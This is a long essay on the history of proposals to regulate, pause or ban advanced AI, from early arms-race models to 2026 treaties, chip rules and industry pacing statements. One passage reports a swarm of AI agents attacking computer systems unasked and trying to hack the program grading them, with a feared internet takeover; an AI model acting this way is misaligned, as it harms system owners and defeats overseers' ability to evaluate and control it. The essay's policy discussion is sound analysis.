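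- Building the machine would be dangerous in itself. Scientists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely improbable, so no leader had to choose between winning and keeping everyone alive. An AI accident could kill everyone, while only the winner would gain from being first.
- Cheating would be easier. Inspectors can look for uranium and large factories, but an AI project seemed to need only skilled people and computers. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might also be able to ignore any punishment.

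A treaty on AI would therefore be more valuable than a nuclear treaty, and harder to enforce. Shulman and Armstrong hoped that early AI systems might help, because a country with a decisive lead could use them to enforce safety rules and take the later steps slowly. But a country would first have to win that lead without causing an accident.

They published a model of the race with Bostrom in 2013. In a simple version, each team has a random level of ability between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the model subtracts it from ability, and the team with the highest result wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving.

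If nobody knows how able any team is, and each team is indifferent between everyone dying and a rival succeeding, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*. The risk of catastrophe is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If each team instead values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, the safety level doubles, which eliminates the risk with two teams but only lowers it to 60% with five.

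In the model, more information can increase the risk. If two bitter rivals can both see who is ahead, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, and the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%. This suggests that letting rivals watch each other without also limiting what they do could be dangerous. The model also supports Yudkowsky's 2001 remark that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

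Shulman and Armstrong wrote mostly about states. A reader commenting on their abstract asked whether a race between companies also deserved attention, a question that later proved important.

The philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent superhuman AI. According to *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Chalmers, they agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Vinge had said the same in 1993. But Chalmers asked about the United States acting alone, and people who reject that may still accept a treaty that binds their rivals.

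### Grants and review boards

Shulman also co-wrote the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper with Yudkowsky and others. They expected a restrictive treaty to be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it gave over competitors. They wanted researchers to study how to avoid an arms race that might be won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed, but said the institute was too small to do all the necessary research itself.

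John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted the government to fund work on the problem. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, rejected bans for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and pointed out that people could do the research "in a garage". He also thought officials knew too little to write requirements for a Friendly AI, or even to define one well enough to offer a prize for it. He therefore suggested copying the way the NIH funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

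McGinnis's proposal was close to Yudkowsky's selective support, but with public money. He noticed that the Singularity Institute seemed to want a hands-off government, and he disagreed. He was also much less worried than Yudkowsky. He thought an AI's indifference to people would be easier to fix than malice, because programmers could make the AI take human values into account. If doing so is harder than he thought, his grants would have brought the danger closer by paying people to make AI more capable.

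*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2012 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, supported restrictions on research. Yampolskiy and Fox called work on general AI without careful safety design unethical. They wanted boards of experts, like those that review medical experiments, to read every proposal and decide whether it might lead to general AI. Work on sorting mail, for example, would be allowed, but any project that might lead to general AI would face measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. They pointed out that university review boards had managed to regulate experiments despite their limited powers. Biologists had also largely kept to the safety rules they agreed at Asilomar in California in 1975.

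A person connected with the institute had proposed in print that a board should be able to stop AI research. Such a board would have had difficulty deciding what to stop. That same year, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that names the objects in photographs, and it beat its competitors by a wide margin. A board would almost certainly have approved it as narrow AI. But its success led the field to adopt deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and deep learning later produced today's general systems.

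The idea of review boards survived. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) cites Yampolskiy and Fox among many earlier calls for such boards. Its main model was the system of committees that oversee laboratory work with engineered organisms. Those committees grew out of the NIH rules that the Foresight Institute had also copied.

LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* describes several other proposals. Kaushal and Nolan argued in 2015 that rules would favor any project that broke them, and suggested that governments fund approved projects instead, possibly through an "AI Manhattan Project". Scherer argued the same year that regulation might work after all, because large companies and governments were doing more of the research. Goertzel and Pitt had suggested in 2012 that governments might act only after a "Sputnik moment", an achievement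 that made general AI obvious to everyone. They worried that general AI might follow too soon for anyone to negotiate a treaty.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought these questions to a much larger audience. Bostrom was an Oxford professor, Oxford University Press published the book, and it became a bestseller. Officials could now read about the danger in a book from a respected university, whereas ten years earlier they would have had to search mailing lists.

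Bostrom gave much of a chapter to competition and collaboration. *Superintelligence 28*, written for an online reading group in March 2015, summarizes his argument. If several teams are close to building a superintelligence and the first will gain far more than the rest, each may give up safety to win. Collaboration would make the work safer and slower, reduce conflict, help people share ideas about safety and spread the benefits more fairly. Bostrom thought rivals might find it easier than expected to agree on how to divide the gains, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot.

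He thought rivals could agree more easily while nobody knew who would win, but that hardly anyone would think the subject important at that stage. A joint international project might also need to isolate itself almost completely from the world, which he thought nearly impossible. For the time being he proposed a "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Researchers and companies could adopt this voluntarily at first, and governments might write it into law later.

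He had no objection to international law, but he did not ask for a licensing system, an inspectorate or a limit on the number of projects. *Superintelligence 29*, from the same reading group, summarises the advice in his last chapter, which was to analyse strategy and build a base of capable supporters, including well-informed donors. Like Vinge, he argued that not everyone would hold back. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and wrote that "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button".

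Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He also sent the reading group some criticisms. He doubted that the simple model of a race fitted real companies, which might invest in safety because their researchers cared about it or their customers rewarded it. He added that a highly secretive international project made less sense if building AI turned out to be long and gradual. A paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk objected that competing teams keep ideas about capability secret as well as ideas about safety, so competition might also slow progress. One member of the reading group, a software developer, expected an international project to produce "a poorly designed, bug-ridden piece of software".

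### Musk and the Future of Life Institute

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He had seen AI's progress up close as an investor in DeepMind, a London company whose program had taught itself to play several Atari video games. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million showed that the AI winter was over.

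The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it held a meeting in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers, Bostrom, Musk and others, including both people who worried about AI and sceptics. It did not admit journalists. Afterwards it published an open letter, which thousands of people signed. The letter asked for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask for a law.

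Musk, who openly favoured regulation, then gave the institute $10 million. By July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, including $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy under Bostrom. That grant was the first substantial funding for the study of AI and government, and was more than 150 times what the Singularity Institute had raised in March and April 2004.

That same month the Future of Life Institute published another letter, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that people do not meaningfully control. Musk signed it, as did many AI researchers. So the institute was willing to ask for a ban in 2015, but not on superintelligence. Many AI researchers disliked the idea of working on weapons, and diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. A ban on superintelligence would have restricted the researchers' own field, and nobody had written one that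 they might support.

In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported, which left 23. Under one, teams were to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety. Another closely followed Bostrom's common good principle. Unsurprisingly, the list did not include a call for a regulator, since a proposal for licences would have failed if just over a tenth of the participants had opposed it. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 but did not make them binding.

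Musk went further that July, when he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. He wanted regulation before a disaster, because he thought governments would otherwise react too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his term cutting regulations, and was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the government should start by learning as much as possible. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such warnings "pretty irresponsible" soon afterwards.

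In October 2016, seven months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, a White House report had already concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Officials had heard the argument while AI was visibly succeeding, and still thought these worries could wait. This suggests that asking the government to act in the 1990s would have failed too, but also that the end of the AI winter was not enough to change officials' minds.

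### OpenAI as another private project

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and was well connected in Silicon Valley, called for regulation in a blog post in March 2015. He wanted governments to monitor progress, require safeguards and fund the groups that complied. He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman AI must not harm humanity, and compared it to one of Asimov's laws. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that officials would impose a similar rule.

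Two months later Altman told Musk in a private email, later made public in a lawsuit, that humanity could "almost definitely not" stop itself from developing AI. He thought that since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project run by a nonprofit, and said it would support all regulation. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion. The backers included Peter Thiel, a former donor to the Singularity Institute.

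OpenAI's founders made the same choice as Yudkowsky, on a much larger scale. They expected somebody to build superhuman AI, did not trust the likely winner, and set up a nonprofit to compete with it. Unlike Yudkowsky, who had wanted to keep regulators away, Altman and Musk asked for regulation. A private project can therefore appeal to people who do not object to government involvement, as long as they think a ban would fail.

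The founders also planned to share their technology. Altman said in an interview that many AIs would probably be able to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas a single dominant AI would have nothing to counteract it (quoted in Alexander, 2015). In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, thought sharing would be a mistake if AI improved very fast. He imagined Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she trusts it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish. If Dr. Good publishes her work along the way, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

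Alexander did not share the founders' fear of one company becoming too powerful, partly because the government could break it up or pass "a complicated regulation". Yet he did not suggest regulating Dr. Amoral. He feared that people were too bad at cooperating. He evidently had confidence in the state's power over monopolies but did not think of using it against the danger that worried him most.

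Bostrom also argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing code and scientific ideas could make the race closer near the end, when a team that delayed for safety might lose its lead. He favored openness about safety methods and goals instead. OpenAI gradually became less open. In 2018 it said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, and in 2019 it at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

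In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became another careful competitor. In the model that Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom had published, each new team raises the risk. Anthropic might still reduce the risk in practice if it cares much more about safety than its rivals and influences them, but its founders could not have known in advance whether it would.

### Governance research at Oxford

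By this time many of the newcomers were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Their politics differed from those of the Extropians. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and fewer than 10% called themselves libertarians. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, announced grants of more than £13 million to Bostrom's institute in 2018.

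Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in Boston in 2017. He expected superhuman AI in strategically important areas within the next several decades, and called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He wanted scholars to work out what humanity's interests were, how countries would probably behave, and which policies could work worldwide. In 2018 he began leading a programme on the governance of AI at Bostrom's institute. The programme became an independent organisation in 2021.

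The subject grew quickly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) included public policy in its survey of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2018 the Foresight Institute, which had once drafted rules for nanotechnology, held a meeting on how the great powers could coordinate over AGI. A white paper based on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), had ten authors, including Armstrong and Yampolskiy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University, in Washington, that would advise officials on security and new technology.

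Much of this work stopped short of proposing specific laws. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) listed what a policy should take into account under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. It described which direction policy should move from wherever it started. The paper is useful for comparing two bills, but it doesn't call on legislators to introduce either.

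### Why they still did not campaign

One of several reasons people gave for holding back was the fear of starting a race, because warning a government that superintelligence is dangerous also tells it that superintelligence is powerful. Shulman and Armstrong thought states that took the idea seriously would have strong reasons to push the research forward and control it. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, written after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, treats American intelligence agencies as likely builders of a dangerous AI. It proposes that researchers pledge to resist or expose unsafe projects, which would at least make managers distrust their staff. One commenter replied that agencies would hire people who had not signed, and so end up with fewer who cared about safety. Another thought that most of the interesting things to say "shouldn't be discussed in public".

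The fear of drawing governments' attention to AI was more reasonable in 2013 than a few years later. In July 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo's victories had probably done more to interest it in AI than anything safety researchers wrote, and researchers could no longer keep governments from noticing AI by staying silent.

People also worried about bad laws. In 2016 a panel of AI experts convened by Stanford University concluded that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. Even Altman, a well-informed supporter of regulation, proposed a version of Asimov's law that nobody knew how to carry out. The risk of writing bad laws was a good reason to study the subject first. But a government could have required companies to report their largest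 training runs without defining intelligence or settling what an AI should value.

Safety advocates may have held back mainly because they wanted to stay on good terms with AI researchers. Many researchers found talk of extinction embarrassing, and in 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Safety advocates needed these people to work on the problem, and a campaign to restrict their research could have driven them away. Even Bostrom wrote in 2017 that faster progress in AI would probably be good in the short and medium term, and that policymakers should monitor the nearer risks. By 2021 many of the people who worried about superintelligence worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, so campaigning for strict laws would have meant opposing their own employers or their friends' employers.

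None of these reasons depends on a dislike of government, and the people who accepted them for years were mostly left-leaning and had plenty of money. Libertarian politics therefore cannot explain why people in this period were reluctant to ask governments to act, though the newcomers had learned much of what they believed about bans from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The reluctance was weakening by August 2021, when the Future of Life Institute urged the European Union to make its proposed AI Act cover general-purpose systems.

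## How the calls for laws and bans came, 2022 to 2026

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace asked people who feared that AI would kill everyone to reconsider slowing it down. She had spent years among them and had noticed that they hardly ever talked about the idea. She ran AI Impacts, a research group long attached to MIRI, and had led the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Just over a year after her appeal, MIRI was campaigning for an international halt.

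### The option people had dismissed

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, condensed years of conversation into a short dialogue. In it, some people spend a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up because it is too hard. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant, "but we aren't delusional".

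Grace then went through the reasons people had given her. Scott Alexander, for example, had argued that a campaign would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, that it would antagonise AI researchers, many of whom were friends, and that worldwide agreement looked extremely hard. Others thought that regulators were too ignorant, or that a slowdown would gain only a few years. Grace also suspected motives that people were less willing to defend, such as hoping AI would arrive in time to save them from old age.

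She thought her friends applied two standards, because they worked harder on alignment problems that looked nearly impossible but dropped agreements that looked just as hard. She also guessed that they tended to treat every force as either zero or infinite, so that a law with any gaps seemed worthless. That guess fits Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter quite well, in which he dismissed laws that would fail if one project in a hundred broke them.

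Her main evidence was that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Genetic changes to human embryos might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country has pursued them, even without a treaty. The embryo example is the better answer to Vinge, who thought no state would give up an advantage. But the temptation to build better AI is much stronger, because it can be useful within months, while the advantage from better embryos would take decades to appear.

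Grace mainly wanted people to think about slowing AI before rejecting the idea, and she did not demand a particular law. Her list of ways to slow it included persuading researchers and funders to stop, agreeing in advance on when to pause, and limiting the supply of chips.

### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's reply

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Researchers would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. Musk, who had just founded his own AI company, xAI, was among the first to sign, along with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio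 and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused its training.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he published his own demands in *Time* magazine:

- All governments would stop new large training runs indefinitely, with no exceptions for their own projects or their militaries.
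- They would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI.
- They would set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower it as algorithms improved.
- They would track every GPU sold.
- If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, they would be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

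He might have allowed an exception for systems trained only on biology, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters. In 2001 he had marked both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign, but now he wanted governments to enforce relinquishment with bombs. A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing the next day, and people laughed.

Officials and executives soon began to take the subject more seriously. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would support an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for any particular law. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more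 than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, which took effect in January 2026.

### MIRI's treaty

When MIRI put policy ahead of research in January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. He also wrote that ChatGPT and other developments of the past year had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss the danger, which gave him a little hope. MIRI's first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better.

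Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same argument to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted an international authority to monitor anyone who owned more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They also wanted to make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods, which would restrict scientists as well as companies. In 1999, Yudkowsky had strongly opposed suppressing research.

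The next month the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on superintelligence, a step it had avoided in 2015. The proposed ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. Signatories of the statement included Bengio, Wozniak and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon.

MIRI researchers then wrote a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep their chips where inspectors could check them.

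An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so sixteen of them at full speed would take 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years, to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Someone who hid a cluster that small would have to run it undetected for that long. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Developers that cross the EU or California thresholds take on extra duties, but the treaty would require them to stop at its ceiling.

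The drafters admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and the financial markets, ending the American lead, perhaps leaking secrets to inspectors, and creating some openings for authoritarian government. They do not expect anyone to adopt it soon, and they propose working towards it in stages. These admissions make the treaty more persuasive than Yudkowsky's article, because a reader can weigh its drawbacks.

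### Plan A

On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, a plan to slow AI down without stopping it. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and now ran the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The plan takes the form of a story that begins with the United States and China making a deal in 2029. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, under which companies in several countries keep improving their systems under a shared ceiling on computing power, and governments make them publish their research. The project does not expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone for safety. Even if the winner did keep control of its AI, the project fears that a tiny group could take over the world.

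The demand for openness reverses Bostrom's 2017 advice, which was meant to protect a careful team's lead. Plan A favors keeping the competitors close together, on the view that the ceiling would stop any of them from pulling ahead. This seems reasonable while the ceiling holds, but if the deal collapses, many companies will be ready to race at once.

The plan depends heavily on controlling chips, as Hibbard's draft of 2003 did. Its main rules are:

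- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers register too, and need permission to resell.
- Data centres register, accept inspections and protect themselves well against cyberattacks.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time.
- Any data centre that trains AI publishes basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and can prove that it is running the code it claims to run.

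From 2030 the two governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Scott Alexander defended the project in *Introducing Plan A* by complaining that nobody else had a plan, only suggestions to regulate a little more or a little less. Some critics thought the plan left out the hardest part. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that the plan explains how the United States and China could see and destroy each other's computing power, but has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. If Washington wanted to raise the ceiling on AI and Beijing did not, each could threaten to switch everything off. Nuclear treaties have a similar weakness, but they usually fix the number of missiles for years. A ceiling on AI would need regular revision, so the two countries would have far more occasions to quarrel.

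Another critic, in a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, thought Plan A was too weak. The critic argued that researchers who publish freely will probably discover a method so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware, and wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the danger, and that restricting speech is generally bad. But he was open to them if they gained enough political support, and said that a stricter alternative, Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

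### Requests from inside the companies

Later that July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other organizations jointly asked the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The published list of signatories, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), grew to 1,171 names, including Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety.

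They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. The wording was mild enough for senior executives to sign. Some of the employees went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that no participant was willing to leave on their own, and wrote that survival required people to coordinate and slow it down.

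Amodei's views had changed considerably that year. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the least sensible people had come to dominate the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme action without evidence to justify it. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

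He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

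Amodei still thought the pause letter of 2023 had made little sense. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, since researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the models of that year. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, but governments could also have used the time to learn how to inspect data centres. In July 2026 his own employees were asking for the tools to do this because they still did not exist.

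President Trump preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

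On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for more than that. He wanted US legislation with at least five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and submit to audits.
3. They admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people keeping control of the process.
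5. The law paces the frontier of AI as a whole.

The fourth would restrict the process that Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to start. Amodei also wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the rules. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But he called a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian countries must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

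Critics doubted that Amodei was the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure causes a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he did not want the industry to police itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Amodei wanted to keep state laws and liability. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that a company that stays in front to set a good example also pushes everyone else towards superintelligence, and he thought the example was still woefully inadequate. Anthropic can partly meet Karpf's objection by supporting a law that binds it, but that doesn't answer Mowshowitz, who objects to how close Anthropic is willing to come to superintelligence before stopping.

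Congress had passed no such law by early December. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats would take over both houses in January and might pass a bill, though the White House might oppose it. They would have some public support. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

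### What changed their minds

MIRI said it turned to governments because alignment research had failed, but the dates only partly support this. Yudkowsky had publicly despaired of alignment by April 2022, yet did not call for a ban until almost a year later. In *Time* he argued that solving safety could take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years it had taken to reach the AI of 2023. His despair gave him much more reason to want delay, but it evidently wasn't enough to make him ask governments for it.

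Amodei's reasons were nearly the opposite. He thought today's models had made alignment research far more productive, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Plan A takes a similar view to some extent, and proposes using the years before 2040 to learn how to build superintelligence safely. People can therefore ask for a slowdown because they think alignment research has failed or because they expect it to succeed, although those who think it has failed will want a much longer one.

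The release of ChatGPT explains the timing better, at least for MIRI. Bourgon said it was one of the developments that had made governments more likely to act. Yudkowsky wrote that, according to his friends, people outside the AI industry who first heard about the risk of extinction said that perhaps nobody should build such an AI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". For more than twenty years he had expected the public and politicians to react with either ridicule or bad laws, and now some of them seemed to understand him.

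But ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. Grace's essay appeared only three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and she had already been discussing a slowdown with people for many months. She had found that arguing for it in person tended to persuade them, so some people were ready to change their minds before officials showed much interest. Amodei and the employees who signed in 2026 wrote about the automation of AI research, which had become urgent much more recently.

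Nearly all the exact terms in these documents depend on the size of data centres, though nobody in them says that it changed their mind. Yudkowsky could not have asked governments to bomb an illegal cluster if he had still expected the decisive work to happen in a basement. In October 2022, two months before Grace's essay, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so governments were already treating these chips as something they could control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special hardware in the data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides trust, where each could check the other's work without learning its secrets. Other kinds of AI activity would be harder to verify.

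Large data centres gave people something specific to ask governments to restrict, but they were not the reason people wanted restrictions. In 2018, OpenAI's researchers published figures on how quickly the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing, and no campaign for a ban followed.

Almost everyone cited the race between companies. The pause letter called it out of control, the employees wrote that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and Plan A predicted that the race would end in disaster. Vinge had described the same pressure in 1993 but concluded that nobody could stop. People now draw the opposite conclusion because they think the competitors might stop together. The competitors are also easier to identify now. Vinge had to imagine unnamed rivals around the world, whereas in 2026 senior people from several of the leading companies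 signed the same statement.

Yudkowsky still believed in 2023 that an AI could become vastly superhuman very quickly, so a change of mind about the speed of takeoff does not explain why he came to support a ban. He wrote in *Time* that people who get superhuman intelligence wrong on the first try do not get to learn from the mistake. In 2001 his belief in a fast takeoff had been part of his case against relying on laws, and by 2023 it was a reason to stop before anyone built superhuman AI. By the arithmetic he had used against relinquishment in 2001, someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 95% if development continues and 97% if a ban fails should prefer a ban even if it has only about a 2% chance of working.

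### Surveillance and the chip rules

Hanson still prefers liability to permits, and More still counts the people who would die while waiting for AI. Other opponents of Plan A thought it would lead to a surveillance state. Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax similarly. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that buy them register and accept inspections. He found these rules extremely annoying for doctors and patients, but they had not turned the country into a dictatorship. He argued that AI chips should be easier to control, because fewer factories make them and bigger companies buy them.

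Alexander guessed that the rules would raise the price of the chips by a few percent, while the price of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would cancel out a 5% increase in about seven weeks. The American chip industry would go from roughly the middle of the range to more heavily regulated than 95% of industries. A chip expert he consulted agreed with the 95% figure, but Alexander's first estimate had been 75%.

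The rules would not cover ordinary computers. AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, are too expensive for phones and laptops. Alexander reported that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run had used AI chips. Plan A estimates that a secret project would need to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. If the total computing power of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to limit production of the devices or have their chips redesigned.

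Alexander also pointed out how much surveillance people already accept. Banks report suspicious customers, and in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly introduced rules that require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well those customers protect the chips. He had seen none of Plan A's critics object. Critics also complained that Plan A would ban new open-weight models. Alexander agreed that this was a real drawback, but he doubted that companies would keep giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train. He also noted that the government had already temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism.

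This is a strong defence of the first few years of Plan A, but a weaker one of a long ban. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that required 5% of the world's devices today would require only about 0.06% of them after four years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more people, or governments would have to restrict research so that methods improved more slowly. MIRI's treaty does restrict research. To enforce that, inspectors have to know what scientists are working on and what they tell each other, which they can't learn by counting chips. So the libertarian objection is fairly weak against rules for a few hundred large buildings, but it gets stronger the longer a government has to keep everyone from building superintelligence.

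Some people thought even the chip rules were premature. Alexander replied that nobody expected governments to adopt Plan A at once. Its authors do not expect it to become politically possible before 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be plainer. For now they want people to know that the plan exists. This is sensible, although in a crisis a frightened government can adopt the harshest parts of a plan and leave out the safeguards. Alexander likewise worried that a government might ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research.

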